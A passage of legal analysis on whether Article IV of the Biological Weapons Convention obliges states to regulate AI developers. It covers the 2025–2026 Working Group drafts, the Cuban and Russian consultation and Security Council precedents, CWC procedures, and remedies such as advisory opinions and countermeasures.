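Paragraph 13 of the October 2025 draft is the most relevant to AI developers. Under it, states developing "necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" the intentional misuse of biology arising from emerging and converging technologies "should take into account national circumstances and relevant international instruments, as appropriate". "Necessary measures" and "prohibit and prevent" come from Article IV of the Convention.

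The word "should" applies only to considering national circumstances and other instruments. The paragraph assumes that states are already developing measures, rather than telling them to do so. This slightly helps the case for regulating AI, because the assumption makes most sense if the drafters thought that Article IV already covers new technologies. The reference to intentional misuse does not exclude rules for companies with no hostile purpose, because only the misuse must be intentional, and a rule for a developer could be a way to stop a hostile user.

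The phrase "emerging and converging technologies" is broad enough to include AI, and because it is general, it will not go out of date. But governments can also agree to it without agreeing that it covers a chatbot. The paragraph concerns the misuse of "biology", so a government could accept that it covers a model designed to alter viruses while denying that it covers a general-purpose one.

The section on national implementation is short and mild. It would encourage states to review and update their laws on the oversight of dual-use materials and technologies, meaning those with both peaceful and hostile uses. A state could do this by regulating AI models. The section mentions laboratories and research institutions, which states should encourage to maintain high standards of safety and security, but no other private bodies, such as software companies.

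The draft's verbs are much weaker than the treaty's:

| Wording | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | Article IV, on taking necessary measures | Binds every state party |
| "should" | October draft, on considering national circumstances | Expresses an expectation |
| "should be encouraged" | October draft, on updating laws for dual-use technologies | Recommends encouraging states to act |
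| "voluntary" | October draft, on codes of conduct and technology forecasting | Leaves the choice to those concerned |

*Slow reading* (Guthrie, 2025) describes a long discussion in December 2025 about which auxiliary verbs to use where. *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2025) reports a related dispute over whether to label as "voluntary" the actions that states are "encouraged" to take. Western European delegations thought the label unnecessary, because encouragement creates no obligation, and feared that it might weaken the encouragement. Russia wanted a clear line between obligatory and voluntary actions, since the text might become part of a Review Conference decision. Both sides therefore assumed that "encouraged" is not binding, so a lawyer could not easily argue later that it is.

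The section on national measures is also mild partly because of how delegates understood the subject. When they discussed it in August 2025, Guthrie (2025) noted that national implementation is by definition each state's responsibility, which limits what the parties can do collectively beyond encouraging and helping one another. Some delegations wanted the text to mention codes of conduct and biological risk management, while others saw no need. Several speakers stressed that laws need enforcement, a point that Japan's experience with Aum Shinrikyo supports.

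### What happened to the text in 2026

The October wording was the chair's draft, and nobody had agreed to it when it appeared. Meyer then shortened the document before the December session, which frustrated delegates whose preferred passages had gone. Guthrie recounts that by February 2026, paragraphs 12 and 13 dealt with the annual reports that states exchange to build confidence. The October paragraph on emerging technologies had therefore moved or disappeared.

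The most recent version that CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* lists is dated 27 August 2026. Guthrie's accounts of the year's sessions do not show whether the October paragraph is still in it, and they record no agreement to name AI or AI companies. They record provisional agreement in February on a paragraph about national measures, which encourages states to raise awareness and provide education. It would be unsafe to cite the October wording as accepted by the parties.

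Opening the August session, Meyer mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to prevent their misuse. Meyer's speech as chair was not a statement by the parties. It shows that governments knew of the danger, which could matter for due diligence, but not that they thought Article IV required them to regulate anyone.

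### What a consensus text would add

A paragraph like October's could count as a later agreement that an interpreter of the treaty must take into account if the Review Conference adopted it. The Working Group's report would not be enough, because the group can only make recommendations to the parties.

The paragraph would be most useful for establishing that Article IV's duty extends to threats from new technologies. A government could then no longer argue that "necessary measures" concern only laboratories, pathogens and people who make weapons. But it would not specify what a state must do about those technologies. A country with many AI developers could cite its "national circumstances" to justify light rules, and its critics could cite them to justify strict ones. To establish a duty to regulate developers, the parties would have to say something much more specific, for example that necessary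 measures include oversight of AI models that could give substantial help with a biological weapon.

Delegates mark agreed paragraphs in green, but they agree to them *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If the document fails, no state has to keep to the paragraphs it accepted. At the meeting on 20 August, Meyer reminded delegates that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" and predicted that some of them would reopen green text in December, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

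Earlier that week, several delegations had refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer asked them what the talks had been for. Such caution is partly tactical. A government may accept a paragraph on technology because it expects something on trade or funding in return, and without that return it no longer has a reason to accept the paragraph.

A failed draft would be poor evidence of what Article IV means, and poor evidence against a duty to regulate AI, because the talks could collapse over sanctions or the financing of a trust fund. Article IV would continue to bind states as before.

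### Where the main powers disagree

Under the October draft, the parties would have welcomed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which advise on codes of conduct for scientists, as one useful model for voluntary use. The United States had favoured endorsing the guidelines in 2022, but in December 2025 it refused to do so unless others were mentioned too, and the following August it proposed deleting the sentence. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note", and Russia disagreed with the American position. The sentence would have required almost nothing of these governments. If they cannot agree on how warmly to mention voluntary advice to scientists, they will find it much harder to agree on compulsory tests for AI companies.

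In February 2026 the United States proposed that future work on verification focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Under that proposal, nobody would check whether governments had taken the measures that Article IV requires, including any on AI. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, though some mainly wanted to include Article X on peaceful cooperation. India asked that any system apply to all parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". In August the United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. These positions concern verification between states, and a government could support binding inspections of laboratories while opposing any rules for software.

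At the meeting on 20 August, India and Norway proposed, as a compromise, that states ensure their national controls on exports and other transfers are consistent with the treaty's objectives and provisions. China thought this too broad and wanted a reference to Article X. Iran supported China and also wanted the text to cover export control regimes, while Russia preferred the phrase "consistent with the Convention". India offered to add "including Article X". The United States proposed a separate paragraph stating that controls on equipment, materials and scientific and technical information are important to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

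The American wording could support a government that stopped a company from supplying model files abroad, because "information" is not limited to physical goods. The Chinese and Iranian wording would help a country that complained of being denied those files. Neither would settle whether a state must regulate its own developers before they release a model publicly.

In December 2025, Iran also argued that new developments in biology with a significant chemical element belonged under the CWC rather than the BWC. Guthrie points out that if the CWC's parties reasoned the same way about biology, work that combined the two fields could fall outside both treaties. Guthrie's objection is convincing, and it matters for AI because using a model to help design toxins combines the two fields. Both treaties already cover toxins, so there is no need to assign each new technology to only one.

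### A scientific body that could examine AI

The draft's proposed science and technology mechanism may matter more for AI than paragraph 13. It would have a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, and could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects, like the one the OPCW's advisers used to study AI and chemical weapons. In August 2026 delegates provisionally agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year.

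Review Conferences are a slow way to respond to new AI models because they meet only about every five years. The last one ran from 28 November to 16 December 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during its first week. Some delegations wanted to let only Review Conferences create temporary working groups, while others wanted to give the annual meeting of the parties that power. If only Review Conferences could create the groups, the experts might have to wait years for permission to study a new kind of model.

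Delegates have long agreed that the experts should act in a personal capacity, but in August they had not decided what to do if one failed to declare a conflict of interest. Such conflicts could easily arise with AI, since many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them. The experts' findings, like the OPCW advisers' report, would not bind any state, but the parties could rely on them if they later wrote a more specific understanding of Article IV.

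### Proposals for AI developers and the case against an agreement

Two non-governmental organisations, INHR and NTI, have proposed duties for AI developers. The policy analyst James Lewis has argued that an international agreement on AI and biological weapons is unrealistic.

Under the Working Group's rules, non-governmental organisations may attend but do not take part in decisions, so their proposals on AI developers can become part of the text only if a government adopts them and no other government blocks them. Russia said in August 2025 that these organisations had submitted more papers to that session than governments had. It also objects to letting observers address the treaty's meetings.

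The Working Group's record considerably supports Lewis's view. Four years of talks have produced language that mostly encourages states to act, and a few states have held up what nearly all the others would accept. Guthrie says Iran and Russia were the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States resisted several passages in August. An agreement on AI would be even harder to reach, because it would affect a valuable industry in which the United States and China compete. It would also need a way to check what companies do with their models, and the parties have not agreed on how to check laboratories.

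However, Lewis's argument is much stronger against a new treaty than against a shared understanding of the existing one. Article IV already binds the parties, so they would only have to agree on what its existing duty means for AI, without negotiating and ratifying a new duty or creating an inspectorate. That would still require consensus, but the provisional agreement on most of the draft suggests that consensus on a modest text is possible.

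States could also act without waiting for consensus. The annual reports they exchange cover legislation, so a government could list its AI law there as a measure under Article IV. By early December, 117 states had submitted reports for 2025, the sixth annual record in a row. As with reports to the OPCW, such entries would be useful evidence of a shared understanding only if many countries made them, including those with the leading developers.

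## The 1997 Cuban and 2022 Russian cases and the procedures for alleging a breach

A government that thinks another country has failed to control its AI developers can already raise the matter, whatever happens to the Working Group's draft. Article V of the BWC provides for consultation, and Article VI lets a state complain to the UN Security Council. Consultation has twice led to a formal meeting of the parties. Cuba requested the first in 1997, after accusing the United States of releasing a crop pest. Russia requested the second in 2022 over biological laboratories in Ukraine and then, according to UNODA, made the first complaint under Article VI. Neither case involved AI, but Russia also claimed that the United States had failed to take the "necessary measures" that Article IV requires, which is close to the claim a state might make about an unregulated AI developer.

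### Articles V and VI of the BWC

Under Article V, the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in "solving any problems" that arise over the treaty's objective or its application. A state can use Article V without alleging a breach. Most consultation is informal, and two governments can exchange notes or talk without telling anyone else.

The Review Conferences of 1986 and 1991 developed a procedure for a formal consultative meeting open to all parties. Any party can request one from the treaty's three depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it should take place within 60 days. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, notes that the parties have also repeatedly agreed that a state accused of a breach should give a specific and timely response. The researcher Jozef Goldblat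 saw as early as 1972 that Article V was weak, because friendly governments can consult without a treaty and a treaty obligation will not make hostile ones cooperate.

Article VI allows a party that "finds" another in breach of its obligations under the Convention to complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. Every party undertakes to cooperate in any investigation the Council starts, and the Council must tell the parties the results. But the Council does not have to investigate. The negotiators considered a companion resolution that would have committed the Council to act on complaints without a veto, and then dropped it.

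### Cuba's accusation of 1997

On 21 October 1996, an American crop-spraying aircraft used against drug plantations flew over Cuba with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman, and released a visible cloud. In December, the Cuban authorities discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that attacks crops, and asked the United States for an explanation. The United States replied in February 1997 that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below and used a smoke generator to show the American aircraft's position, and that the aircraft had released no liquid, according to Cuba's account as reprinted in The Militant, an American socialist newspaper.

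Cuba did not believe this and took the matter to the UN Secretary-General in April. The US State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba invoked Article V, and the parties met in private in Geneva from 25 to 27 August. British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired the meeting.

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some states thought the meeting had lacked the time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. On the second view, an accused state satisfies Article V by attending and making a statement, so the article would require very little.

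According to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar told reporters that both the flight and the infestation were real but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them. Twelve states then sent written observations. On 15 December Soutar told the parties that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed. Cuba had asked for an investigation, which the United States opposed, but Cuba took the matter no further.

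State B could face the same difficulty in a case against State A. It might prove that the company released the model and that the private group worked on the toxin, but not that the model made a difference. Fourteen months passed between the flight over Cuba and Soutar's letter. A similar delay would also hurt State B's case, since an AI company may replace its models several times in that period.

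### Russia's accusation of 2022

Since the 1990s the United States has paid to secure dangerous pathogens in former Soviet countries and to employ the scientists who know how to handle them. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that Ukrainian laboratories in this programme were doing military research for the Pentagon. Russia took the allegation to the Security Council three times before it sent the United States any questions. It sent them on 13 June and gave the United States ten days to answer. The United States replied that the documents attached to the questions were practically unreadable and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and requested a formal meeting.

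Russia submitted several papers to the meeting. In one, *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), it pointed to 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax at an institute in Odesa, which it considered hard to explain by peaceful research. It also objected to projects on diseases that migratory birds and bats can carry, and to a 2015 American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes over enemy troops.

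According to *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022), the United States replied that the programme was meant to keep pathogens and expertise away from weapon makers, and that Article X encourages such cooperation. It said the bird projects collected data on avian influenza as part of an international effort, and that Russia had taken part in similar work with the United States until 2014. It also said the patent gave nobody permission to build the device and only let the owner stop others from doing certain things with it.

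The meeting reconvened from 5 to 9 September with 89 parties present, and 42 of them made statements. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) says only that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome, although Zanders reports that Russia failed to persuade the overwhelming majority. The United States later complained that, before the American and Ukrainian delegations had begun their joint presentation, Russia had circulated a draft statement concluding that its questions were unanswered.

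Both meetings failed because a finding needs consensus, so the accuser and the accused both have to agree with it. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* suggests letting a large majority decide instead. That would produce an answer, but The Trench concedes that the answer would be a collective judgement by governments rather than a statement of fact.

### The Security Council vote of November 2022

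Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October 2022. It argued that Ukraine and the United States had not given the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). It attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members that would report by 30 November. On 2 November, China and Russia voted for the draft, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

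The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), the official record, is the best available guide to what governments expect of an Article VI complaint:

| State | Vote | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Abstained | A formal investigation needs a "compelling prima facie case" |
| Mexico | Abstained | Russia had not provided credible evidence, should not sit on the commission, and had allowed only 28 days |
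| Norway | Abstained | Russia had not shown "probable cause" and had not complained in good faith |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | The Council first needs broad agreement on when and how to use Article VI |
| France | Against | The Geneva meeting had already examined the evidence, and Russia had nothing new |
| China | For | Russia's questions remained partly unanswered, so an investigation was reasonable |

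These explanations do not amount to an agreed standard of proof, but a future complainant should expect to show credible evidence at the outset. The Trench infers that a state whose complaint has already failed under Article V will need substantial new evidence. These requirements are a sensible protection against propaganda, but they are hard on an honest complainant, which may want an investigation because the accused state holds the evidence.

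Zanders argues that the Council treated the draft as procedural, which would mean that no permanent member could veto it. The argument relies on the president's announcement that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes", which did not mention a permanent member's negative vote. This is weak evidence, because a draft with two votes in favour fails whether it is procedural or not, and presidents use the same words when a substantive draft falls short of the nine votes it needs. The president used them in December 2014, when a draft on Palestinian statehood received eight votes and the United States voted against it. Zanders also reports that the lawyers of at least one permanent member considered Russia's draft substantive.

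### Whether the procedures cover a failure to regulate

Article V clearly covers a dispute over whether Article IV requires a state to regulate AI developers, because that is a problem in "the application of the provisions" of the BWC. State B could raise it before anyone had made a toxin.

Article VI requires a breach of obligations under the Convention generally, not just of the ban on weapons in Article I, so on its face it covers breaches of Article IV. An omission can be a breach, so State A would have a weak argument if it claimed that a state that has done nothing is not "acting" in breach. It could more reasonably object that the Security Council deals with threats to peace and should not spend its time reviewing software regulation. That is a reason for the Council to decline a complaint, but State B would still have the right to make one.

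Russia's case is the closest precedent. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) names Black & Veatch, CH2M Hill and Metabiota, three American companies that worked in Ukraine for the Pentagon. It concludes that the United States failed to take "the necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons. In another paper, Russia said that Article IV obliges the United States to prevent banned activities by anyone, including "individuals and legal entities". No speaker at the vote on 2 November objected that Article VI does not cover breaches of Article IV.

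This silence gives State B only a little support, because the other governments rejected Russia's factual claims and so had no need to discuss the scope of Article VI. The companies were also government contractors, so Russia's main accusation was that the United States had itself paid for weapons research, whereas State B would be complaining that State A had failed to regulate a company it had neither hired nor instructed.

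Russia's papers might be more useful against Russia. If a Russian developer's AI models helped someone abroad make a weapon, other states could point out that Russia had applied Article IV to companies working outside their home country. A government's arguments in one dispute do not settle what a treaty means, but contradicting them in a later dispute is embarrassing. China would be in a slightly easier position because it supported an investigation without endorsing Russia's claims.

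The patent dispute is also relevant, because a patent, like a published model, makes a design available to people who might misuse it. The United States answered that granting a patent does not authorise anyone to build a weapon. State A could similarly say that it never authorised misuse of the model. This defence is stronger against a claim under Article I than one under Article IV, because a duty to prevent can cover acts that the state has not authorised. The United States seems to have recognised a real policy question. It pointed out that several parties, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested "further discussions on best practices" for handling such applications.

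### Evidence about a private company's model

State B would first have to show what the model could do when the group used it. It would need tests of the same version, with the same safeguards, and a comparison with what the group could have learned from textbooks and search engines. A general claim that AI makes weapons easier to build would not meet the standard that Ghana or Norway described.

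Although models published for download are the hardest to control, they are the easiest to examine. State B could keep an exact copy, use the file's digital fingerprint to prove that the copy matched the company's release, and invite independent experts to repeat the tests. If the company ran the model as an online service instead, State B would need the company's help to test it, and the company might have already altered or withdrawn that version.

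State B would then have to prove that the group relied on the model. If the group had run it on its own computers, the police might find the conversations there. Otherwise the records would probably be with the company in State A. State B should let outside experts copy any seized computers early, because a printed conversation is easy to fake. Zanders similarly points out that Russian forces had occupied the Ukrainian laboratories for months, so investigators could not have ruled out tampering.

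Some of the evidence against State A itself would be public, such as the absence of any law on AI testing. The reports that BWC parties exchange each year might also help. But according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 74 of 113 such reports were restricted, so outside researchers cannot check them. What State A's officials knew would be harder to prove. State B could make that easier by sending them a written warning as soon as it learned of the danger, since they could not later deny having received it.

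Under Article VI, a complaint should include "all possible evidence". The best proof that a model gives dangerous help is the help itself, but State B should not circulate instructions for making a toxin. When Russia submitted a complaint of more than 300 pages, the Council's president distributed all of it. State B would have to submit a summary and offer the details to a few trusted experts, but the BWC has no procedure for this. UNODA could not test the model either, since it told the Council in 2022 that it had no mandate or resources to investigate allegations.

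### State A with a veto

Suppose State B has arrested the group, has good evidence that the model helped it, and believes State A breached Article IV by having no rules for its AI developers.

State B would do best to start with questions, such as what tests the company had run, whether any official had seen the results and whether the company could block similar requests. The BWC sets no deadline for the reply. If the answers were poor, State B could request a formal meeting, where State A could prevent any finding against it by withholding its agreement. Any other party could do the same, so having a Security Council veto makes no difference at this stage.

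The meeting could still be worthwhile. State A would have to explain its policy to dozens of governments, and State B could publish its papers, as the parties did in 2022. State A would also find it much harder to claim ignorance if another of its companies released a similar model a year later.

State B's next step would be to complain to the Security Council. Any UN member can submit a draft resolution on a matter it has brought to the Council, but a Council member has to ask for the vote. State A could veto a substantive draft even if the other fourteen members supported it.

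Article 27(3) of the UN Charter might help State B. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on measures to settle it peacefully, which can include an investigation. But permanent members have largely ignored this rule for decades, and both Russia and the United States voted in 2022. State B could also argue that creating a commission is a procedural decision and therefore not subject to the veto. The Council's president accepted such an argument in 1959, when the Council sent a subcommittee to Laos over Soviet opposition. State A would reply that the great powers declared in 1945 that the veto applies to decisions to investigate.

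A veto would put some political pressure on State A. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate each veto within ten working days, so State A would have to defend its AI policy in public. The Assembly could criticise State A but could not force it to open the company's records.

### State A without a veto

If State A had no veto, State B would need nine votes in the Security Council, with no permanent member voting against. A permanent member might vote against because it is an ally of State A, or because it has its own AI companies and dislikes the precedent.

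If the Council did order an investigation, Article VI would oblige State A to cooperate. That ought to include a serious effort to obtain the company's test results and its records of the group's conversations. State A could not justify refusing by citing gaps in its own law. This is the only point at which the BWC could require a government to obtain information from an AI developer for other countries to examine.

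The investigators would begin without rules. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022), submitted five days after it lost the vote, Russia acknowledged that the parties had never adopted procedures for Article VI. It proposed that a group of government experts write some by 2026, but the Review Conference did not create the group. The Council would have to decide who could test the model, where, and how to protect the company's secrets.

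After an investigation, Article VI requires only that the Council inform the parties of the results. The BWC gives neither the Council nor the parties a specific power to penalise a state that has breached Article IV. The Council could order sanctions under the UN Charter if it found a threat to peace, but it seems unlikely to find one in a single failed attempt to make a toxin. The UN Secretary-General can investigate without the Council's approval, but only if someone has allegedly used a weapon. The Lieber Institute observes that false allegations do not lead to independent fact-finding under the present system, and the same could easily happen with a true allegation.

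### Clarification under the CWC and the Navalny exchanges

Toxins also fall under the CWC, so State B could turn to the OPCW. Under the treaty's Article IX, a state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days, with enough information to resolve the doubt. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to obtain a better one. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting state can ask for a special session of all the parties. These steps are much more definite than anything in the BWC. Zanders notes that the OPCW's bodies have to act on a complaint, whereas the Security Council can ignore one.

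The poisoning of Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition politician, shows that a deadline may achieve little. Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. A German military laboratory identified a nerve agent from the Novichok group, and the OPCW's analysis supported the finding. Russia denied responsibility and demanded evidence from Germany. It also invited OPCW experts to visit, but Russia and the OPCW could not agree on terms.

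In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, including what it had done to investigate the use of a chemical weapon on its territory. Russia replied two days later, within the deadline, mostly with questions of its own to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Those four governments answered, but no state changed its position. The exchange is still a useful precedent for State B because it shows that governments use Article IX to ask what another state has done about a crime, as well as whether it committed the crime.

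### Why challenge inspections fit AI models poorly

Any CWC party can also request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another party's territory to resolve a question of possible non-compliance. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members decide, within twelve hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection.

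An AI company's office is a location, so State B could request an inspection of it, but the inspection would probably reveal little. Inspectors collect samples, look for chemicals and examine equipment, and they normally have no more than 84 hours on site. A model leaves no residue to sample. Its files may be in several countries, and looking at them does not show whether the model can help someone make ricin. Experts would have to test the model with questions at length to find that out, and they could do so from anywhere if the company gave them access.

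The confidentiality rules make this worse. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may protect sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors can still learn a great deal from the pipes and tanks at a chemical plant, but most of what they need at an AI company is on the computers. State A would have to make a reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way, but it would strongly influence what they saw.

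A challenge inspection would also be an odd way to prove a failure to regulate, since State B can read State A's statutes to see whether it has an AI law. An inspection would be much more useful if State B suspected that the company had an automated laboratory where someone was making a toxin.

### Measures and disputes under the CWC

Unlike the BWC, the CWC provides for penalties, which are set out in Article XII. If a state ignores a request from the Executive Council to correct a problem, the Conference of the States Parties can suspend its rights under the treaty. In more serious cases, the Conference can recommend collective measures or bring the matter to the Security Council. It can take these decisions by a two-thirds majority, and no state has a veto. In April 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW after investigators found that the Syrian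 air force had used chemical weapons.

In theory, State A would therefore be more exposed under the CWC than under the BWC. But the Conference is very unlikely to punish a government for having no AI rules when it has not punished states that lack even the penal laws Article VII expressly requires. The Executive Council would more likely ask State A to explain its policy and report back.

Under Article XIV, states that disagree about what the treaty means must consult each other. They can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent", so State A could block a referral. The Conference and the Executive Council may also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question within the OPCW's work, if the UN General Assembly authorises them.

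### Standing, courts and countermeasures

The attack took place in State B, so State B has a clear claim to be the injured state. A third country, State C, might want to complain because it fears being attacked next. Articles V and VI of the BWC allow this, since neither requires the complaining state to have suffered harm.

General international law probably also allows State C to invoke State A's breach. Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows an uninjured state to invoke a breach of a duty that protects a collective interest of the treaty's parties. The International Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning when Belgium sued Senegal over its failure to prosecute a former dictator for torture, and when The Gambia sued Myanmar over alleged genocide. Preventing biological weapons is at least as much a common interest. State C could demand that State A end the breach,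 promise not to repeat it and compensate State B, but could not claim compensation for itself.

The International Law Commission also gives disarmament treaties as an example of treaties under which one state's breach may injure all the others, because each state gives up its weapons on the understanding that the rest will do the same. This reasoning fits a secret arsenal, but a state's failure to pass an AI law would not normally change every other party's position so drastically.

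Even if a state has standing, the International Court of Justice can hear its case only if both states have consented, and the BWC has no clause that gives such consent in advance. Belgium and The Gambia could sue because the Torture and Genocide Conventions have such clauses. Some states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction more generally, but the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, and neither China nor Russia currently has a general acceptance in force.

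An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice is more promising. The General Assembly could ask the Court whether Article IV of the BWC requires states to regulate AI developers, as it asked about climate change, and no state could veto the request. The opinion would not be binding, but it would come from judges rather than governments with an interest in the outcome. The main risk for supporters of regulation is that the Court might find that Article IV imposes no such duty.

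State B could also consider countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make another state comply. For example, it might suspend a trade concession it owed State A under a treaty between them. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. State B would first have to call on State A to comply and offer to negotiate. It could not respond by neglecting its own BWC duties, because it owes them to every other party as well. The law is less clear on whether State C could take countermeasures, since the International Law Commission deliberately left that question open.

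State B's greatest risk is being wrong about the law. If a court later decided that Article IV did not require rules for AI developers, State A would have committed no breach, and State B's suspension of the trade concession would be unlawful. Because the duty is so uncertain, State B would be safer with unfriendly measures that are lawful whether or not State A has breached the treaty. It could withdraw voluntary aid or, if its trade agreements allowed, bar the company from its market.
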